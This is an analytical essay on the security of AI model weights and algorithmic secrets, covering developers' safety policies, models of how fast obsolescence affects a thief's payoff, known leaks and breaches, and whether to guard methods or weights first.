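Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include security at roughly SL4 for the more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

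Anthropic can now justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risks from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve. The company must also explain how its models compare with its competitors'. Under its strictest commitment, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

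Anthropic makes a stricter commitment for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It promises to keep its present protections or replace them with equally strong ones, with no exception for cases where an open-weight model can give the same help.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that earlier versions of the policy also allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for the company to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. That seems right, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

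Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others took similar measures.

None of these clauses automatically lowers protection when an open-weight model catches up, partly because the companies define danger by comparison with earlier technology. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to a would-be maker of biological weapons with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model that is dangerous by these standards will still count as dangerous after everyone can download an equivalent, so somebody has to decide openly that guarding it no longer helps.

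### What happens to old weights

Some developers publish the weights of models they have replaced. In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok-1, four months after launching it. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. By then DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had published stronger models, so a thief would have gained little from stealing Grok 2.5, and xAI lost little security by releasing it.

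A developer should test an old model again before publishing its weights, because the developer cannot watch for misuse or cut off users once the weights are public. OpenAI's framework therefore treats releasing the weights of an unchanged model as a change that can require a new review.

Other developers keep their old weights private. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released. One reason was to keep old models available for research. Like a stock of plutonium, this growing archive has to be stored, but most of the weights in it become less worth stealing every year.

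Anthropic's rules on such archives have become less direct. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model, so a dangerous model needed the right safeguards even if nobody was using it. The 2026 version requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering models in public use and some of those in internal use. Anthropic can choose whether to include a retired model. Its promise about chemical and biological weapons still seems to apply to retired models, because that promise depends on what a model can do. But outsiders will find it harder to check how well the company guards a model that no longer appears in its reports.

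### Reasons to wait before relaxing

When a developer isn't sure whether an old model still needs strong protection, it should lean towards keeping that protection in place. Guarding the weights for three months too long wastes some money and inconveniences researchers, but a developer that relaxes three months too early and has the weights stolen cannot get them back.

A developer will often be unsure what its model can do, because tests can underestimate the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated a model was low. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. For example, Z.ai greatly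 improved GLM-5.2 through further training.

These errors also affect the comparison with open-weight models. Because open-weight models trail further on private tests than on public ones, a developer that relied on the public scores could relax its security months before an equally capable model was publicly available. Testers could also underestimate an open-weight model, but that would only lead the developer to protect its weights for longer than necessary.

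Old weights can also help a thief copy or attack newer models. They may reveal an architecture that the developer still uses. Companies often build several releases on the same base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a thief with the older release lacks only the later training that went into the newer one. The thief could also study the old model at leisure for weaknesses in its safeguards that newer models might share. Old weights therefore need strong protection until the developer stops using the old model's base and methods, which may be well after an open-weight model has matched its scores.

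Finally, Brundage mentions models trained on very sensitive data. A thief may be able to extract some of that data from the weights, and the data stays sensitive even after a better open-weight model is released. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, it has to guard the weights for as long as it would guard the records.

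## Does fast obsolescence make weights less worth stealing?

Fast obsolescence makes stolen weights worth less to a thief who steals them late, needs months to put them to use, or could wait for a free equivalent. It is much less of a deterrent to a thief who gets the weights early and can use them immediately. A state that can do both may even have more reason to keep its access to a developer's network, so it can steal each new model as it appears.

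### What delay costs a thief

Suppose a stolen model gives its thief some advantage each month over people who use free models. As an illustration, let this monthly advantage fall in a straight line from its full size on release day to zero L months later. A thief who takes the weights when the model is a months old, and needs another d months to put it to use, has

r = L − a − d

months left. On a graph, the model's full value is a triangle L months long. The thief gets only the thin end, a smaller triangle of the same shape that is r months long. The area of a triangle grows with the square of its length, so he keeps (r/L)² of the full value.

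GPT-5 went unmatched for about eight months. If L is 8, a thief who steals a month-old model and needs a month to use it has six of the eight months left, but only 56 percent of the value, because the model is worth most in its first months. If he steals it after four months and needs two more to use it, he gets 6 percent of the value. The table compares this with plutonium, on the pessimistic assumption that plutonium loses all its value in a century.

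| The thief's timing | Weights matched after 8 months | Weights matched after 4 months | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals on release day, uses it a month later | 77% | 56% | 99.8% |
| Steals after 1 month, uses it a month later | 56% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Steals after 4 months, uses it 2 months later | 6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Steals after 1 month, stores it for 2 years | 0% | 0% | 95.9% |

A straight-line decline understates the value some thieves would keep. An attacker who needs a particular ability may keep his whole advantage until somebody publishes a model that has it, and then lose it in a day. He would keep r/L of the value, which is 75 percent where the straight line gives 56 percent, and 25 percent where it gives 6 percent.

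Whether a theft is worth attempting also depends on what it costs. Suppose an operation costs $10 million, RAND's upper limit for a routine operation by a leading state, and succeeds half the time. If the model would be worth $100 million to the thief on release day, the expected return before subtracting the cost is $28 million for the early theft in the second row and $3 million for the late theft in the third row, so only the early theft is worth attempting. If the model would be worth $1 billion, even the late theft has an expected return of $31 million. Obsolescence therefore deters thieves only when the model's release-day value isn't much larger than the cost of stealing it.

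A thief who can steal each new model gains much more than one who steals only once, whereas someone who has stolen enough plutonium for a bomb has no reason to replace it with newer plutonium. Suppose the developer releases a model every three and a half months, and the thief gets each one a month after release and needs another month to start using it. The model he is using is then between two and five and a half months old, and on average it gives him 53 percent of the full monthly advantage. Over a year, he gets nearly three times the value of the single early theft.

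### Weapons that expire

Intelligence agencies have long owned cyber weapons, which also lose their value. A cyber weapon is a program that exploits a flaw in somebody's software, and it stops working on any computer whose owner has fixed the flaw. Using the weapon may also reveal it, so the agency has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for a more important occasion.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this decision into a formula. They describe a weapon by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if he uses it now. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner uses the weapon only when they reach some threshold. If q is the chance of that happening in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w a discount for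 gains that come later, the weapon is worth

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, w is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is only 10 percent, the owner should use the weapon at once, whatever he rolls, but if it is 100 percent, he should wait for a four or higher.

The formula is even simpler for a stolen model. The thief can run his copy in private without using it up, so S is about equal to P and the last term disappears. V is then largest when qG is largest, so the thief should use the model at every opportunity. A nuclear bomb is the opposite case, because exploding it uses it up (S is 0) but it loses almost nothing in storage (P is close to 1). In the same dice game, the bomb's owner should wait for a five or a six. If the payoffs double with each number, from 1 to 32, he should wait for a six.

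This reasoning applies to the stolen copy, but the thief's access to the developer's network is a separate asset. That access could last for years if he is careful, but he may lose it the first time he takes something as large as a frontier model. Axelrod and Iliev find that waiting is more worthwhile when access is unlikely to survive being used, when it is likely to last if unused, and when very high stakes arise only rarely. A state with good access might therefore ignore several ordinary models and save its one chance for a much more important one. A state that expects to be able to steal repeatedly would do better to start now.

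Cyber weapons last longer than their reputation suggests. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 attack programs and the flaws they exploited, all from a private research group whose work resembled a state's. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became known within about a year and a half, but another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed only 5.7 percent of the group's flaws. Once developers had found a flaw, they took a median of 22 days to exploit it (Federal Times, 2017).

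By these figures, an unknown software flaw lasted about ten times as long as GPT-5 went unmatched. Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws, and the data end in 2016. Flaws probably don't last as long now that defenders search with AI, as they did with Mythos Preview. Axelrod and Iliev expected something like this, arguing that when more people look for flaws, each one is more likely to be found by someone else, so its owner uses it sooner and buyers pay less for it. More open-weight developers should similarly lower the price of stolen weights.

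Ablon advises attackers to rely on a specific flaw only for short operations, and suggests that a plan that can use any flaw may last longer. A thief of weights could similarly target a developer and take whichever model it has at the time of the break-in. RAND's largest class of operation takes several years, so a state that begins one usually cannot know which model it will steal.

Attackers can keep using a software flaw after it becomes public, because many people are slow to install the fix. *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as finding that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure. A stolen model likewise keeps working after an open-weight equivalent comes out, but by then other attackers don't need to steal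 it.

Perishable weapons favour rich and well-organised attackers, who can replace them. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyber weapons benefits great powers and may help explain why states use them less than they use espionage tools. The same probably holds for model weights. A great power can pay for repeated break-ins and have engineers and chips ready, which keeps d short. A small group that gets lucky once has a single copy, which loses value while the group looks for somewhere to run it.

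### Who could wait?

Someone who wants a model as good as today's best one can often wait instead of stealing it, because somebody will probably publish an equally good model later. Waiting avoids the expense of a break-in and the risk of prison. It wouldn't help someone who wants eight kilograms of plutonium, because nobody is going to release that to the public.

Most criminals can wait for free models to catch up. Someone who writes fraudulent emails or breaks into neglected computers already has free models that are good enough, so a better one would only raise his profits somewhat. Axelrod and Iliev treat criminals who sell stolen card details as having constant stakes, meaning that one month's takings are worth about as much as another's. Such a criminal gains nothing by saving a weapon for later, so he should use whatever he has as soon as he can and for as long as he can. He would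 use a stolen frontier model in the same way if he got one cheaply, but he has little reason to spend $1 million and several months getting one.

A criminal who wants to sell the weights has a harder problem. Smugglers of highly enriched uranium could keep it for years while they looked for a buyer. If a seller of weights needs four months to steal the model and find a customer, and the customer needs two more to get it running, 6 percent of the value is left. The customer also can't be sure of being the only buyer, because the seller still has the file and can sell more copies. Extortion might suit the thief better, since a developer might pay to keep a new model from being published, but that threat also weakens every month.

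Terrorists may be less able to wait, because a free model could arrive only after defences have improved. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that a group that wants to cause harm may also gain about as much from an attack at one time as at another, and so would use a weapon immediately. A group that needs a model's help to attack a power grid benefits from having it before the grid's operators have adapted to it. But RAND's scale groups terrorist organisations with crime syndicates, which SL3 should stop. For most of them, stealing from a well-guarded developer is harder than waiting. A group planning an attack several years ahead loses little by waiting, especially if it wants a biological weapon, because defences against disease improve slowly.

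A company that wants to sell a cheap copy of the leading model can wait and build on an open-weight one, but this won't put a company ahead of its competitors, because they will download the same file on the same day. A company trying to get ahead would also struggle to sell a stolen model openly, since the owner might recognise it and sue. It can also keep up through distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale.

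If the agencies are right, those firms put considerable effort into copying models that would be out of date within months. That is good evidence that companies still want a rival's abilities even when the model will soon be obsolete. It also suggests why a company might distil a model rather than steal its weights. Distillation gives a less faithful copy, but the company can repeat it with each new release without breaking into the data centre where the weights are.

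States have the most varied reasons to steal, and some of those reasons are urgent. A spy agency that wants to read a rival government's messages this winter gains little from an equivalent open-weight model released next summer, because the rival may have repaired its systems by then. A government may also want to know exactly what an adversary's best model can do, or to study it for weaknesses. An open-weight equivalent would not help, because the government needs that particular model.

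A state that steals weights to catch up in AI as a whole gains more the further behind it is. China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December 2026, so stealing an American model of ordinary quality would have moved Chinese developers forward by only about three months. A country with no leading developer would gain more, but it can download the Chinese model for free.

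Waiting also depends on other companies continuing to publish their weights, so a thief who expected them to stop would have more reason to steal.

### Gains that outlast the model

A thief can use a stolen model to get things that stay useful after the model is obsolete. Someone who steals the world's best hacking model can use it to find unknown software flaws while it is still ahead, and store them. If the flaws last anything like the 6.9 years in Ablon's data, he will still have some of them long after the model is free to download. He also keeps any documents he stole with its help.

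The most serious objection to relying on obsolescence is that a thief might use a stolen model to build a better one before the stolen one becomes obsolete. This could happen if the stolen model speeds up AI research, and its successor would then speed up research further.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Dean describes it, China's national AI project steals Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company, in early 2027. China is then about six months behind. Dean argues that a lead in AI can compound when the AI speeds up research.

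His forecasts give each side a multiplier for how much AI speeds up its research. A multiplier of 4 means researchers do four months of ordinary work in one month.

| Date in the scenario | American company | Chinese project | Chinese speed as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027, after the theft | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

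If the theft alone raised the Chinese project's research speed from 1.5 to 4 times the ordinary rate for four months, the project would do 16 months of ordinary research in that time instead of six. It would keep the extra ten months of progress after Agent-2 became obsolete.

But that progress soon saves less time. By August the Chinese project could do ten months of ordinary research in one month, and the American company could do it in 12 days. The thief nearly catches up in speed and then falls much further behind than before, because the American company keeps building new models and guards them better. Still, if research speeds up fortyfold between August and December, a month's head start might matter more than a year's does now. The figures are invented for a scenario, so we can't tell from them whether the gain would last, but they do show that it depends on whether the thief can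 keep improving on his own or steal again.

Lasting gains also reduce how much value a thief loses by stealing late. If what he learns is proportional to the time he spends using the model at an advantage, the late theft in the earlier example keeps 25 percent of its value instead of 6 percent, though stealing early is still better. These gains go mainly to states and AI companies, since a criminal group that stole Agent-2 would have neither the chips nor the researchers to build Agent-3.

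A state might also wait to use its access to a developer's systems until it can steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research. In Dean's scenario, the theft prompts the American company to raise its security to SL4, and the US government steps in. A state that expected this reaction would be foolish to reveal itself by stealing an ordinary chatbot a year earlier. Fast obsolescence may therefore make ordinary models safer but do little to protect the model a developer most needs to keep secure.

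### Leaks and break-ins so far

The known leaks of model weights don't look like the work of thieves weighing how many months of advantage they would gain. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted it online on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. Two US senators complained in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that it was now available to anyone in the world without oversight.

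The leaker acted early, which is the best choice under the payoff calculation, but gave up the whole advantage at once by releasing the model to everyone. Someone who leaks for fun, fame or principle does not care how many months of exclusive use are left, so obsolescence does little to deter them. It does limit the damage, because the public would soon have had an equivalent model.

The other well-known leak was of a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of "an old model", VentureBeat reports. Although Mistral considered the model old, it equalled or beat the company's strongest published model in most early tests by users, according to the AI news site The Decoder. So the public gained something from a model that its developer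 had already moved past. A watermark like this one might also make a company hesitate to sell a stolen model as its own.

In March 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, had two accidental leaks, neither of which is known to have included model weights. One revealed that the company was testing a new model, Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The other exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026).

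In April a small group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. As far as anyone has reported, they could use the model but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The incident shows that outsiders can get access to a new model within hours, well before obsolescence has reduced its value.

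There were two more cases in October 2026. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached internal data such as meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. In the other case, prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported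 in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone reaching its weights.

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but many security professionals expect it to happen. Dean reports that at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Two disagreed and four were neutral. The group was small, and people who choose to attend an AI security workshop may be more worried than their colleagues. They also answered two months before DeepSeek-R1 came out, when they had less reason to expect free equivalents so soon. Respondents were not asked how much the stolen weights would be worth.

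The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because a theft that leaves the original in place is easy to miss, and a state can use its copy in secret. At a second workshop, in January 2025, ten participants gave the US government a 46.9 percent chance of finding out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which attacks using unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. If a theft stayed hidden that long, a model like GPT-5 would already have a free equivalent by the time its developer noticed.

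A developer that notices a theft may not tell anyone. The public learned from press reports that hackers had stolen product secrets from OpenAI in 2023. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes a security lawyer, Ilia Kolochenko, who thought the breach had probably happened and was probably not the only one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public has a one in four chance of hearing about any theft of weights by a state. If there had been three such thefts, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 0.75³, or 42 percent. Someone who initially thought three thefts and no thefts were equally likely, and has heard of none, should now put the chance of no thefts at about 70 percent. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show why states held back, if they did. They may have thought the weights would lose their value too soon, failed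 to get past the defences, or decided to wait for a better model.

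## Do thieves turn to algorithmic secrets instead?

Some thieves have good reason to steal algorithmic secrets instead of weights, because a technique can improve every model they train, whereas a stolen model soon has a free equivalent. But techniques also go out of date, and a thief needs chips, data and engineers to profit from one. The best-known thefts and lawsuits at AI companies concern know-how, probably because it is easier to take than weights, not because thieves have calculated how fast weights lose value.

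### One model, or every later one

Someone who steals the weights of GPT-5 can't turn them into GPT-6, but if he learns how OpenAI trains its models, he can use the same methods to train each new model of his own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage", in contrast to the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights.

An algorithmic insight may apply to the main training run (a better way to clean training data, for example), to later training, or to running the finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes datasets, hardware, the weights themselves and ideas that are already public.

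One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. A thief who had obtained the core technique before researchers described it in 2017 would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model he trained afterwards much more useful.

An algorithmic insight is worth more to a developer that does more training. If it halves the computing power needed for a given result, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training gains the equivalent of another $1 billion, while one that spends $1 million gains only another $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that goes on serving customers, but a rival of that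 size could still gain billions from a good secret. A small thief would gain far less, whereas a stolen model is equally capable whoever runs it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model without training one from scratch. With such a technique and a freely downloaded model, a criminal group might not need to steal a frontier model.

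### How many months an insight is worth

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, an insight that cuts it by a factor of m is worth

12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

months of ordinary progress. When efficiency triples every year, an insight that halves the need for computing power is worth about 7.6 months. When efficiency rises sixfold, the same insight is worth about 4.6 months, because everyone else makes up the difference sooner.

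| The insight cuts the computing power needed | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| by a tenth | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| by half | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| to a tenth | 40 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| to a hundredth | 80 months | 50 months | 31 months |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to anything from a sixfold gain to a near-doubling each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six times a year.

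The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They write a model's capability as

C = k ln(F) + b,

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability rises when a developer uses more of it with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes models of several sizes built in the same way. They got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

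The three generations gave very different values of k, and the full range for the yearly gain runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. If the true figure were 50, halving the computing power needed would equal only two months of progress. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

Progress may have sped up since those studies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's models going back to 2023. He said algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in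 any single training run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

If Kaplan is right, more of a leading company's advantage lies in its methods, which gives a thief more to steal. But faster progress makes each method worth fewer months of progress.

### When a secret stops being worth stealing

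The months in the table measure how far ahead a secret puts its holder, not how long the secret stays useful. Suppose a secret halves the computing power a developer needs and works equally well alongside everyone's later improvements. If efficiency triples every year, the secret keeps the developer 7.6 months ahead for as long as nobody else has it, even if that is ten years.

An insight can lose its value when a better technique replaces it or when someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these as separate tests, and an insight can do well on one and badly on the other.

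The transformer, a network design from 2017, still underlies almost all modern language models, but its inventors at Google published it that year, so it gave Google no lasting secret. A fix for a fault in one company's training software might never leak, yet become useless within a year because the company replaces the software.

Large, lasting insights seem to be rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Between these jumps, researchers made small refinements. A typical secret may therefore be worth a few weeks, though an exceptional one may be worth years.

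#### From o1 to R1

The best-documented recent case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to get similar behaviour, so nobody needed to steal the basic idea after that. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, notes that DeepSeek's approach resembled what OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier.

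The insight made a very large difference. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and the full version of o1 scores 2.28. Before the spring of 2024 the frontier rose by about 0.35 a year, so the gap equals about 17 months of progress at that pace. By their formula, it also equals a roughly twentyfold increase in training computation. Using the values of k from the three Llama generations, the increase would be anywhere from 13-fold to 70-fold.

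Some of that improvement may have had other causes, but probably little of it came from a better base model. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well before the later stages of training. So the method was worth well over a year of progress, but OpenAI's lead in using it lasted only about four months after release.

Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project, once called Q*, which some staff had seen as a breakthrough in 2023. If this was the method behind o1, OpenAI kept it to itself for at least 14 months. A thief inside the company in late 2023 would have gained much more than one who arrived after the release.

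OpenAI's release also showed other developers that long reasoning worked, so they knew it was worth pursuing and roughly what to aim for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. They contrast it with subtle training tricks that leave no obvious sign in the finished product. Those tricks probably stay secret longest, and they are the ones a rival most needs a spy to get.

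#### Knowing the idea and getting the benefit

A rival may understand an idea long before it can use it well. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's later speed-up might have come from starting to train for reasoning at large scale. If so, Anthropic took most of a year after DeepSeek published the basic method to get its full benefit. A thief would then still have plenty to steal after the basic idea became public.

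This explanation is disputed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 to help from AI. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for research explains a good part of the speedup and puts AI's share below half. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the matter, because the company keeps most of the relevant evidence secret.

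METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also tend to keep quiet about how much computation each model took. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish admitted that disclosing even the 10^26 FLOP figure put the company at some competitive disadvantage. Anthropic evidently doesn't assume that its rivals already know everything it does, though companies may redact more than they need to.

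Some of these secrets concern unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased model for hints, so they have not yet imitated whatever improved this one the way they imitated o1.

### What the thief has to bring

A thief who can't train models can't use a stolen training recipe himself, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that he could sell it to someone who can. The buyer would have to trust him, because testing the recipe may take an expensive experiment, while testing a stolen model can take just an afternoon.

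#### Computing power

Many techniques help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. It might save a developer 10 percent at 10^20 operations and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Measurements also suggest that gains depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a developer using only 10^16 operations might have gained twentyfold.

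Developers also need computing power to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the speed of research is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

A laboratory with as many researchers as the leader but a hundredth of the computing power would make progress at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. Stolen results would help it a great deal, because it could skip the experiments it doesn't have the computing power to run, including the many that fail.

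Stealing algorithmic secrets can save a lot of money. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other things, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of its research, but it does show how little of a developer's spending goes to the final run.

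The developers with the most to gain are therefore those with enough chips to train a good model but too few to explore every idea themselves. That describes several Chinese companies, whose supply of chips is limited by American export controls, but not terrorist groups or ordinary criminal gangs.

#### Data and people

A stolen training method may depend on data that the thief doesn't have. For example, if a company trains its model on millions of corrections from its users, a thief who steals a description of the method still won't have the corrections.

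Written instructions also leave out tacit knowledge, which engineers learn from experience and may never write down, such as which warning signs in a training run matter and which they can ignore. A rival usually gets this knowledge by hiring the engineers. California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. An engineer there can move directly to a rival laboratory and use his skills, but he can't take his employer's files.

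Companies have less need to steal algorithmic secrets when they can legally hire the people who know them, much as free models reduce the need to steal weights. A company that hires a rival's best engineers gets their judgement as well as their ideas. A foreign state may find it harder to recruit those engineers openly, and so have more reason to steal.

### Which to guard first

The disagreement about priorities is largely about whether a company can keep secrets at all and whether its rivals have enough chips to use them.

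Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets need protection before weights do. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, and that weights would become critical only when models could do AI research themselves. But companies were already discovering the methods that would produce those models, so he wanted the highest security for secrets "years before" the same level for weights.

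Aschenbrenner expected that a few years of well-kept secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. That equals two to four years of progress at the rate he assumed, with efficiency improving about 3.2-fold a year. He found it ironic that the United States was accepting large losses to make computing power perhaps three times as expensive for China, while leaking secrets that saved China about as much.

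His forecast is hard to check. He expected a few American companies to be far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and thought key breakthroughs would leak to China within two years. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed frontier. Leaks would explain that, but so would independent discovery, published research and distillation. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable rival can close much of a gap even when no one has shown that it stole the method.

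Brundage thinks protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome. People can remember them, repeat them in a sentence or two and carry them to a new job. Keeping researchers from sharing ideas also slows their work, since fewer people look at each problem. He would still protect some secrets for a while, but he would put the largest joint effort into weights. He argues that secrets matter only because somebody runs them on computing hardware to make or use better weights, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

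That argument depends on export controls working, and Brundage assumes that the United States will keep them. Guarding OpenAI's weights would not stop a rival with OpenAI's methods and enough chips from training an equivalent model. If China had all the chips it wanted, Aschenbrenner's order of priorities would look better.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company can pick a different level for each asset. If it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights, it might protect them against routine operations by leading states (level 4) and its insights only against opportunistic professionals (level 2). But weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a company that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights adequately too.

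The top security level for insights would change researchers' lives more than the top level for weights. It could involve travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a ban on working across the most sensitive projects. At a workshop in May 2025, RAND's experts disagreed about whether this was worthwhile, though most people on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive.

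A company that spends years building an isolated facility will have new secrets and models to guard by the time it is finished. A short shelf life still weakens the case for such measures, because the facility would come too late to protect a secret that lasts four months.

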